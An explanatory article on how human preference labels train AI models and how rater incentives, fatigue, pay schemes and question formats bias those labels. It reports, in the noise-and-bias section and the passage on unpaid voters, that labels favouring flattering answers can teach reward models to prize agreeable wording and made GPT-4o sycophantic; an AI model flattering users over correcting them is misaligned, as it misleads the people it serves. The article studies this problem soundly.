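# Bias in human preference data: rater incentives, fatigue and the limits of pairwise comparison

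## What a preference label is and how it trains an assistant

Human preference data record the choices people make when they compare answers from AI systems. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these records, so a habit or mistake that recurs in the choices can end up in the assistant's behaviour.

An assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of web pages, books and code to predict the next piece of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Practitioners call the work that closes this gap post-training. Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement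 learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, for example by testing the code it writes, and training makes answers that pass more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgments of which answer is better.

Developers use human preference judgments when no program can check the answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer or which reply is kinder. Another reason, which Lambert gives in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves.

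### From one prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user writes that savings growing at 6% a year will double in about 17 years, and asks whether that is right. It would be roughly right for simple interest, but with compounding the money doubles in about 12 years. The model produces two answers. Answer A corrects the figure and explains compounding, while Answer B praises the user's calculation and confirms the 17 years. A rater (a person who judges model answers, either for pay or as an ordinary user who votes) reads both and picks A.

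A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it as four items: the prompt, the first answer, the second answer, and a 1 or a 0 for the rater's choice. It leaves out the rater's reasons, so choosing answer A for its arithmetic produces the same label as choosing it for its length. Some interfaces also let raters mark how much better one answer is, as in early work on Claude, which used an eight-point scale. According to Lambert, though, almost everyone reduces these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

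A reward model turns many labels into a scoring rule. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by taking a language model, removing the final layer that produces words, and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a dataset can hold many more labels than separate acts of judgment. These pairs are far from independent, since one misreading of the prompt can affect all of them. When the team shuffled such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

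Training towards high scores comes next. The assistant writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all; the reward model stood in for the raters. Because a reward model makes mistakes, training for high scores also favours whatever it overrates. The team's partial remedy was a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In simplified form, training maximises the average of

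$$r(x,y) - \lambda \,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the assistant gives that answer now, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 2.3λ in score.

Raters preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own raters and researchers. When the team held out one-fifth of its raters at a time, the reward model predicted their choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters it had learned from. Its predictions therefore carried over well to new raters, although they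 all came from the same screened pool.

Direct preference optimisation, the other standard method, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the same pairs to make chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

### What a score means

To get from choices to scores, a reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater chooses A is

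$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Rearranging shows that the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1−P)), equals the score difference r_A − r_B.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, the answer that corrects the savings sum. The odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.85, so A should score 0.85 higher than B. An even split corresponds to a gap of zero, a 60% preference to 0.41 and a 90% preference to 2.20. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point by convention, and they used the average score of answers that their own raters had written.

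Training finds the gap by trial and correction. For each label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69 per label. A gap of 0.85 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. A gap of 2 gives 0.73, so a reward model that greatly overestimates the preference for A does worse than one that gives both answers equal probability. But each pair usually has only one label, so the reward model can estimate a 70% preference only by pooling pairs whose answers share some feature. That feature may be sound arithmetic, but it may also be length or a warm opening line.

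The formula also assumes that every answer has a single position on one scale, but Lambert notes that real preferences have several dimensions and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Noise and bias

If 70% of raters choose A and 30% choose B, it would be a mistake to count all the B choices as errors. Liu and colleagues stress that a preference typically has no true label, because people may legitimately want different things. Even close colleagues differ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, reports that its researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when comparing four texts at a time, compared with the 25% that guessing would have produced.

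Some labels are wrong, and the harm they do depends on whether the errors have a consistent direction. Label error is noise when it has no consistent direction, as when a tired rater clicks at random, and bias when it favors the same kind of answer across many labels, as when raters keep choosing the answer that flatters the user.

Of raters who read with care, 70% prefer A. If noise turns a fifth of all labels into coin flips, which is how Liu and colleagues model a careless rater, the careful labels contribute 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 and the coin flips contribute 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, so A wins 66% of the labels. The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. A would stay ahead at any rate of coin-flipping below 100%, because mixing a majority with an even split moves it towards half but never past it.

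With 25 labels, the sampling error is about nine percentage points, so an unlucky batch will occasionally put B ahead. With 1,000 labels, the error is 1.5 points and A's lead is beyond doubt. But even with a million labels, A's share will settle at 66%, not 70%. To recover the original preference, a developer has to know what share of the labels were coin flips and correct for them: (0.66 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.70. A fifth is a realistic share, since Liu and colleagues cite several studies that put noise above 20% in many preference datasets, though some of that may be honest disagreement, which is hard to tell from noise without true labels.

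Suppose the mistake is harder to spot, so that only 60% of careful raters prefer the correct answer. If bias sends a fifth of all labels to the agreeable answer regardless of its merits, the correct answer gets 0.8 × 0.60 = 48% of the labels. The score gap is then −0.08, and the reward model ranks the agreeable answer first. If that fifth had been decided by coin flip instead, the correct answer would have received 58%.

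More labels make this worse. With 100 labels, 48% looks like a tie because the sampling error is five points. With 10,000 labels, the error is half a point, and the dataset supports the wrong order with considerable statistical confidence.

The larger the majority careful raters would give the correct answer, the larger the lean towards agreeable wording needed to flip the pair. A lean affecting more than one label in six is enough to overturn a 60% majority, while a 70% majority takes about 29% of labels and a 90% majority about 44%. When the correct answer is also the agreeable one, a lean of 20% raises its share from 60% to 68%. Agreeable wording therefore wins more often than it should, so the reward model can learn to give points for the wording itself, and training towards high scores may then enlarge the effect.

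### Where human labels still enter in 2026

Much of post-training now runs without a human rater. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage (a rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer). Lambert thinks that, on balance, reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than the initial training on text. But automatic checks cover only part of what makes a good answer to a prompt like the savings question. A program can confirm that an answer gives 12 years, but it can't easily check whether the explanation would be clear to someone new to compound interest or whether the correction is condescending.

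Laboratories still collect human choices for judgments of this kind. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026), in a summary of Gemini's training data, lists human-preference data alongside instruction examples and reinforcement learning data, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gives the same list. Google's customers can also supply their own labels. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how to tune a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a dispreferred response, and recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to define in other ways. The recent evidence for OpenAI is second-hand. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays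 a report by the news site 404 Media that the company uses human "AI trainers". It is much harder to find out how many labels these companies buy and how much the labels affect training. Lambert calls the collection of such data the most opaque part of modern post-training.

NVIDIA has published more than most about its open Nemotron models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its engineers describe a general training stage that combines RLHF with automatic checks and sends each answer to a suitable scorer. A competitive-programming answer, for example, gets a reward of 1 if it compiles and passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. The engineers then train specialist copies of the larger model, Super. For the reasoning specialist, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges whether answers in mathematics and science are right. The chat specialist learns mainly through RLHF, partly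 on newly collected preference data, though the engineers don't say who supplied the labels. The final model then learns from all the specialists, with the chat specialist guiding 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. These percentages cover only one late stage and don't show how many human labels were used, but they do show that RLHF is clearly part of the main training process.

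Instead of the plain reward model of 2022, NVIDIA scores chat answers with a generative reward model, or judge, a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites research in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones. NVIDIA trained its own on HelpSteer3, one of its preference datasets, on synthetic safety examples, and on human votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released both its largest model and the judge used to train it. Replacing the rater with a judge does not remove the rater's bias, because the judge is itself trained to match the recorded preferences.

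Human choices can also shape the criteria used to judge a model's output. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes training one model to write marking criteria for research reports, while a second model applies those criteria. The first model earns a reward when its criteria place the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Its other rewards depend on correct format and an AI judge's assessment of the criteria, so human judgment enters directly only through the comparison of reports.

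## Recruiting and paying raters: what the incentives reward

Companies get preference labels from crowdworkers, vendor-managed contractors, specialists such as lawyers and doctors, and ordinary users who vote without pay. A label that took ten minutes of checking looks the same in the dataset as one that took a glance. The number of raters who do the checking depends a good deal on what they gain by it.

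### Who supplies the labels

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather alignment data, reports that Anthropic mainly recruited its early raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an open online marketplace where crowdworkers pick up small tasks. The company hired US workers with MTurk's "master" qualification, looked for the most prolific among them, and later added people from Upwork. It did not screen them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. Choosing raters by how much work they completed rewarded speed but not care.

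A vendor recruits managed contractors and assigns them to a developer's project. The raters for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (2025) worked for Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. Many of Google's raters work for the vendor GlobalLogic, some through staffing agencies. The Nation (2025) reported that the agencies' cut left those raters with about two-thirds of their co-workers' wages.

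Careful work may help a contractor keep a place on a project, but projects also end for reasons unrelated to quality. In November 2025 Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI, closed a project that paid thousands of workers $21 an hour and offered them places on a new one at $16, according to Business Insider reporting cited in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). A screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads joined and lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

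Advertised rates for specialists are far higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering that sum to civil rights attorneys, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour or more. Rates vary widely even within a field. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of advertised pay, put law, medicine and finance work at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. Some of this work is writing marking criteria or model answers, not choosing between two replies. An expert can spot errors that other raters miss and has more to lose from dismissal. But even at a high hourly rate, raters earn the same for careless work as for careful work unless someone can tell the difference.

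Unpaid users, such as visitors to Arena or people who click a thumbs-up in a chat, gain almost nothing from a careful vote. It may improve the assistant a little, but everyone shares that benefit, however carefully they voted. Unlike hired raters, users asked the question themselves and know what they wanted, but they are also free to reward an answer for being pleasant. In 2025, user votes appear to have helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic.

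### Pay, timers and rejection

Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day. Few of the workers who have described their conditions in any detail earn attorneys' rates.

The fullest recent account of American data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may well be over-represented. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of rules exist than of how common each one is.

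Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for this time. A worker on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns $11.76 an hour.

Many vendors set an estimated time for each task. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet such times, more than half felt the times were often too short for accurate work. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for that reason. One man who works for the vendor Telus said that if he spends ten minutes checking a video with a five-minute allowance, he gets five minutes' pay. A former worker for the platform Outlier described tasks that expired after one hour and paid nothing if unfinished.

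When paid time per task is capped, hourly pay works much like piece pay, because raters aren't paid for any time beyond the allowance. Without a cap, they lose no pay by reading an answer twice. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian article that describes a Google rater whose allowance fell from 30 minutes to 15 for tasks in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Reading 500 words takes perhaps two minutes, so most of the lost time must have been for checking.

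Some projects allow more time. A contributor to the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff recalled having up to three hours at first for tasks with several turns of conversation, and every task went through a review before the client received it.

Rules about rejected work are often unclear. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% of respondents thought the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear, and some had tasks rejected without learning why. Nearly a third had been suspended, mostly without pay. A former Outlier worker said that managers answered appeals by saying "it's a numbers game" and that more good work would raise the average. A penalty encourages care only if the rater can tell that carelessness caused it. Google also made it harder to decline unsuitable work. It had previously told raters without the relevant expertise to pass the task along, but in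 late 2024 it began encouraging them to judge the parts of an answer they understood.

Pay is far lower elsewhere. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that workers earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms for 12.3 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour. Of these workers, 83% gave financial necessity as their main motive. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South were unpaid for about a third of their time on platforms. None of these sources compares the labels of well-paid and badly paid raters, but they show that many workers have reason to finish quickly and little reason to expect a reward for slowing down.

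### How much care a rater chooses to take

Liu and colleagues turn this problem into a model. A rater judges a share e of the comparisons with care and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful rater would choose answer A with probability p, the label favours A with probability

$$P(A)=e\,p+\frac{1-e}{2}$$

The rater picks e, the effort share, after seeing how the company will pay. More care takes more effort, and each further step takes at least as much as the last. The company would like a high e but sees only the labels. Since people may honestly prefer either answer, it can't tell from a single label whether the rater was paying attention.

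The company checks a sample of n items and bases pay on the result. Whatever form the check takes, a careful judgment must pass more often than a random guess. The simplest contract pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater passes enough checks.

Suppose a rater gets a $100 bonus for passing at least 85 of 100 checks. A careful judgment always passes and a coin flip passes half the time, so if she takes care on 70% of items and flips a coin on the rest, she will pass 85 on average. Each extra percentage point of care takes effort that she values at $1.

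At 90% care, the rater is almost certain to get the bonus. Easing down to 81% saves her $9 worth of effort and gives her about a 2% risk of missing the bonus, which lowers her expected bonus by $2. Easing down further to 70% would save another $11 worth of effort, but her chance of the bonus would drop to 57%, lowering her expected bonus by about another $41. She therefore stops near 81%, where one more percentage point of care would add about as much to her expected bonus as the extra effort is worth to her. Above that level, the bonus is so safe that more care barely raises her chance of getting it.

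Now the company checks 400 items and requires 340 passes, which is still 85%. If the rater stayed at 81% care, her risk of missing the bonus would fall to about one in 10,000. But the larger sample measures her effort more precisely, so she needs less margin. She reduces her care again, to about 77%, where the risk is about 1%. The company has quadrupled its checking but only halved the number of missed bonuses.

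Liu and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. The rater's margin above the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n/n), and her chance of missing the bonus in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The company can offset the smaller margin by setting a higher threshold, but it can't remove the risk that she misses the bonus, and a rater who dislikes risk will take the job only if the average pay is higher. That extra pay is the source of the company's loss, which Liu and colleagues measure against an ideal case in which the company could see e directly.

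Pay proportional to measured quality has no threshold. In the same example, the company could add $2 for every percentage point on the pass rate. If the rater judges one more percent of the comparisons carefully instead of flipping a coin, her pass rate rises by half a point, because half of the coin flips would have passed anyway. She earns $1 more, however careful she already was. Her pay still depends on luck, but the variance of her pass rate is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of checked comparisons, and so is the extra pay she needs for bearing the risk.

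| Checks per rater | Loss with a pass/fail bonus | Loss with proportional pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 44 | 25 |
| 1,060 | 25 | 9 |

Each column sets the loss at 100 checks to 100, so the figures show how fast each loss shrinks, not which scheme's loss is larger to begin with. Quadrupling the checks cuts the loss from proportional pay to a quarter, while a pass/fail bonus needs more than ten times as many checks for the same improvement. These rates hold strictly only when n, the number of checks, is large. Under the model's assumptions, no contract can beat the 1/n rate of proportional pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same slower rate for a pass/fail bonus based on known-answer questions.

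The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that raters dislike risk. If they cared only about average pay, which seems unlikely for people who struggle to pay their bills, a proportional scheme would match the ideal case with any number of checks. The second is that raters can adjust their effort by small amounts. If they could only choose between fixed levels, such as 50% and 90% care, they could not gradually reduce their effort towards the threshold, and the loss from a pass/fail bonus would shrink exponentially with n. Frick and colleagues proved this in 2023 for a fixed list of effort levels. Liu and colleagues reply that effort in annotation is naturally a matter of degree, which is surely right for someone who works through hundreds of comparisons a week.

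The assumption that e is the same for every item is weaker. A rater under a timer will probably save effort on the items that take the most work, such as long answers and difficult facts. If the company's checks are mostly short and easy, she can still pass them easily. The model also treats careless labels as random, so its formulas don't cover the bias added by a hurried rater who always picks the longer answer.

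Some projects do tie part of the pay to quality. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for search systems rather than a preference dataset, received $7 an hour, with an adjustment of about 10% for quality. That adjustment comes to 70 cents an hour, or about 12 cents for each ten-minute question. The suspensions that American workers described are closer to a pass/fail contract with a hidden threshold. Hiding the threshold makes it harder for raters to do only enough to meet it, but it also leaves them unsure what kind of care would keep them above it.

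### Paying raters to agree

A cheap way to measure quality is to compare each rater's labels with those of other raters and pay for matches. Suppose a rater judging the savings question prefers answer A, which corrects the user's sum, but expects 65% of her colleagues to choose B, which praises it. If she is paid $1 for matching another rater, she can expect to earn an average of 65 cents for reporting B and 35 cents for reporting A.

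She earns 30 cents less by reporting her honest opinion, and she could have earned the larger sum without doing the arithmetic. When many raters reason like this, the labels record their guesses about one another's answers. These guesses can also be self-fulfilling. If all the raters expect the others to report B, each earns the most by reporting B, even if most of them privately prefer A.

Economists address this problem with a method called peer prediction. The company uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will choose, then pays the first rater based on the forecast's accuracy, not on whether the two raters agree. Liu and colleagues cite an early version by Miller and colleagues (2005).

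Suppose the company knows that a colleague picks B 65% of the time when the rater prefers A, and 80% of the time when she prefers B. It then forecasts a 65% chance that the colleague picks B if she reports A, and an 80% chance if she reports B. A rater who prefers A believes that the true figure is 65%, so she gets the more accurate forecast by telling the truth. If the payment is $1 minus the squared error, she earns 77.25 cents on average by reporting A and 75 cents by reporting B. The company can widen this margin of about two cents by scaling up the payment.

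The scheme works only if the company knows the 65% and 80% figures in advance and the raters share those expectations. A rater's own preference must also help predict what others prefer. If the forecast were 65% in both cases, the two reports would pay the same. Even when these conditions hold, honest reporting pays best only while the other raters are honest. If all of them report B, the higher forecast is more accurate, so a rater earns more by reporting B too, whatever she prefers.

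A later scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) does not need the advance figures. It subtracts the rate at which two raters would agree on unrelated items, so a rater gains nothing by always giving the same label. But it assumes that each item has a correct label and that raters find it more often than not. These assumptions suit questions such as whether a photograph contains a dog much better than they suit preference data. They fail for the rater in this example, who has good reason to think that most of her colleagues will miss the mistake.

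### When raters use language models

Raters who want to save effort can also ask a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested how common this was on MTurk around 1 June 2023. They paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, and received 46 usable summaries from 44 people. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote for an earlier study.

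The classifier marked 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as synthetic at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. These two results are the source of the often-quoted range of 33–46%. The sample was small, and the confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave some support, since the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

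In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and estimated that about a third used a language model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then split 720 people among nine conditions to see what would discourage it. Estimated use was 27.6% with no request or obstacle, 24.0% when people were asked outright not to use a model, and about 16% when that request was combined with an obstacle, either showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

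Asking workers afterwards did not reliably reveal whether they had used a chatbot. Of 31 workers whose work showed strong signs of chatbot use, such as an impossibly short completion time, only 11 admitted it. The synthetic summaries kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were also much more alike.

The team expected its figures to become outdated quickly, and noted that new tools could already read images and work without copy and paste. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to the rate of language model use among raters in 2026. By 2025 vendors were treating the problem as routine. Both Scale AI and Translated took measures to stop raters from using language models while they labelled *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

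A summarising task may also be a poor guide to comparison work. Writing 100 words takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds, so pasting the chatbot's text saves the worker most of the effort. Choosing between two answers takes one click, and a rater who doesn't want to read them can guess faster than she can paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot. Chatbot use should therefore be rarer in simple comparisons, but it could be just as common where the answers are long, the facts are hard to check, or the rater has to justify her choice in writing. Veselovsky and colleagues left open whether their estimate would apply to tasks less suited to a language model.

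Using a chatbot to choose preference labels would also be harder to detect than using one to write summaries, because a classifier can examine a summary's hundred words but a label is a single 1 or 0. It would bias the data rather than add noise as guessing does, since raters who consult the same chatbot would all carry its biases into their labels. Such a rater might well look diligent, because a chatbot tends to make similar choices each time and gets many known-answer questions right. If the scheme pays for measured quality, she would receive the bonus.

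## Writing the question: choices, ratings, ties and order

The developer decides whether raters choose between answers or score them, whether they can declare a tie, how many answers each question covers and what "better" means. Each decision can change the labels, even if raters are careful and well paid, because they can only answer the question they are given.

### Ties and strength of preference

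In the simplest format, the rater sees two answers and must choose one. This is quick, and every label fits the Bradley–Terry formula, which doesn't allow ties. But a rater who sees no difference still has to choose, and her label looks the same as one from a rater who saw a large difference.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers: 45 prefer A, 25 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If the 30 choose at random, A wins by about 60 votes to 40, a score gap of 0.41. If they all pick the friendlier answer, B, it wins by 55 to 45. A tie button would show that 30 raters saw no difference, but the developer must still decide how to count them. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives 60 to 40 again. Dropping the ties leaves 45 votes against 25, which raises A's share to 64% and the gap to 0.59.

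*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, uses half votes for ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tried several methods of handling ties on votes from Arena and found that dropping them made two models look easiest to separate. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), rankings from the usual formula, Bradley–Terry, did poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws.

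A tie may reflect an easy or objective question rather than two equally good models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using 106,000 Arena votes and two smaller sets, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Rating systems borrowed from games such as chess move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Skipping those updates slightly improved the systems' predictions of later votes, by 0.5–3% in relative terms. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the models' ratings made almost no difference.

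*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a different pattern, with a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models that had many votes, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The two analyses use different sets of votes and measure closeness differently, so both may be right. Raters give the same tie label whether the models are equally good or the question was too easy to separate them.

A tie button also lets raters avoid a difficult choice. *GenArena* (2026) tested an AI judge that compared images. When the judge could declare a tie, it did so for nearly 40% of the pairs in which people saw a clear winner. Removing the option raised its accuracy on those pairs from 54.9% to 83.9%. A hurried person might well use the button the same way. But the test left out pairs that people considered level, so it doesn't show how much harm a forced choice does on such pairs.

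Asking raters how much better the preferred answer is adds a decision but no extra reading. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better". Stronger preferences would be expected to be more consistent, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

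In *Command A*, the five-point scale did not change the ranking of models, but it made raters more confident in their choices. Ranking whole models is a coarse test, so the strength of a preference could still matter for a reward model, which learns from individual pairs.

### Scores for single answers

A rater can also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 7. If both answers are bad, both scores will be low, whereas a forced choice would only show which one the rater preferred. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many answers, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. The drawbacks are that one rater's 5 may be another's 6, and that many answers get the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge gave equal scores to both answers in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but called only 3.9% of them ties when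 it compared the answers directly.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people can prefer one option to another without valuing it more highly. They offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

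After choosing the safer bet, students put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. The opposite inconsistency occurred only about 6% of the time. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money, with careful instructions and three chances to settle on each answer. After choosing the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time.

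Lichtenstein and Slovic think naming a price for a bet draws attention to the prize. People start from the $16 prize and adjust downwards, often not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment compared choices with prices, although Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the result as a reversal between choices and ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness agree with choices, since both depend mainly on the odds. The reversal shows that the form of a question can change what people attend to, but it doesn't predict that scores and choices will conflict when people judge chatbot answers.

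Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons agree. People scored answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model, from 1 to 7, and also compared them in pairs with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these mismatches were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). In 14% of all pairs, the answer with the higher score lost the comparison. But both formats produced a winner in only 41.5% of pairs, and in a third of those they picked different winners.

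In one such case, raters who compared the two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored each answer separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for straying from the instructions. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between raters rather than between formats. When Bansal and colleagues checked one rater's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner.

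The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the score-trained model's was 5.

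In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people rate answers and choose between them, to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the format. They used 720 pairs of answers from an early Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two raters judged each pair, from a group of 33 students on a graduate computer science course. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items reshuffled, they chose between the answers and marked the difference as none, small or large. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

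Neither scores nor comparisons produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. This is evidence against the common view that comparisons are more reliable.

A rater's scores and choices matched exactly for 60% of pairs and contradicted each other for 12%. Two raters contradicted each other on 19% of pairs when both made choices and on 14% when both gave scores. Changing the format therefore reversed nearly as many labels as changing the rater. Each rater did each task only once, so some of the 12% may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the format.

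Raters disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, and the two formats' sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. That is plausible, but with only two raters per item, a single careless label can make an item look ambiguous, which would also reduce the overlap.

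AI judges also give scores that don't match their comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread mismatches in every model it tested, especially on hard pairs.

### Picking the best of several answers

A rater who picks the best of five answers settles four of the ten possible pairs, while a full ranking settles all ten. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) first had six trained raters pick the best of five summaries, then had them rank as many of the top summaries as they wished. Ranking took more time, and agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. The raters were also new to the ranking interface after six months with the old one, so ranking may not be the only cause of the drop. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

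To train a reward model on such choices, a developer pairs the winner with one of the losers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what the model then learns. Suppose an answer is better than a share F of all the answers the assistant might give, and each set contains N answers. In the simplest case, where the rejected answer is a fresh random draw and no single answer is common, the learned score is

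$$r = (N-1)\ln F + \text{constant}$$

An answer better than 90% of the alternatives therefore scores 0.59 above a median one when N is 2, and 2.35 above it when N is 5. Neither answer's quality changes, so the wider gap comes entirely from the format.

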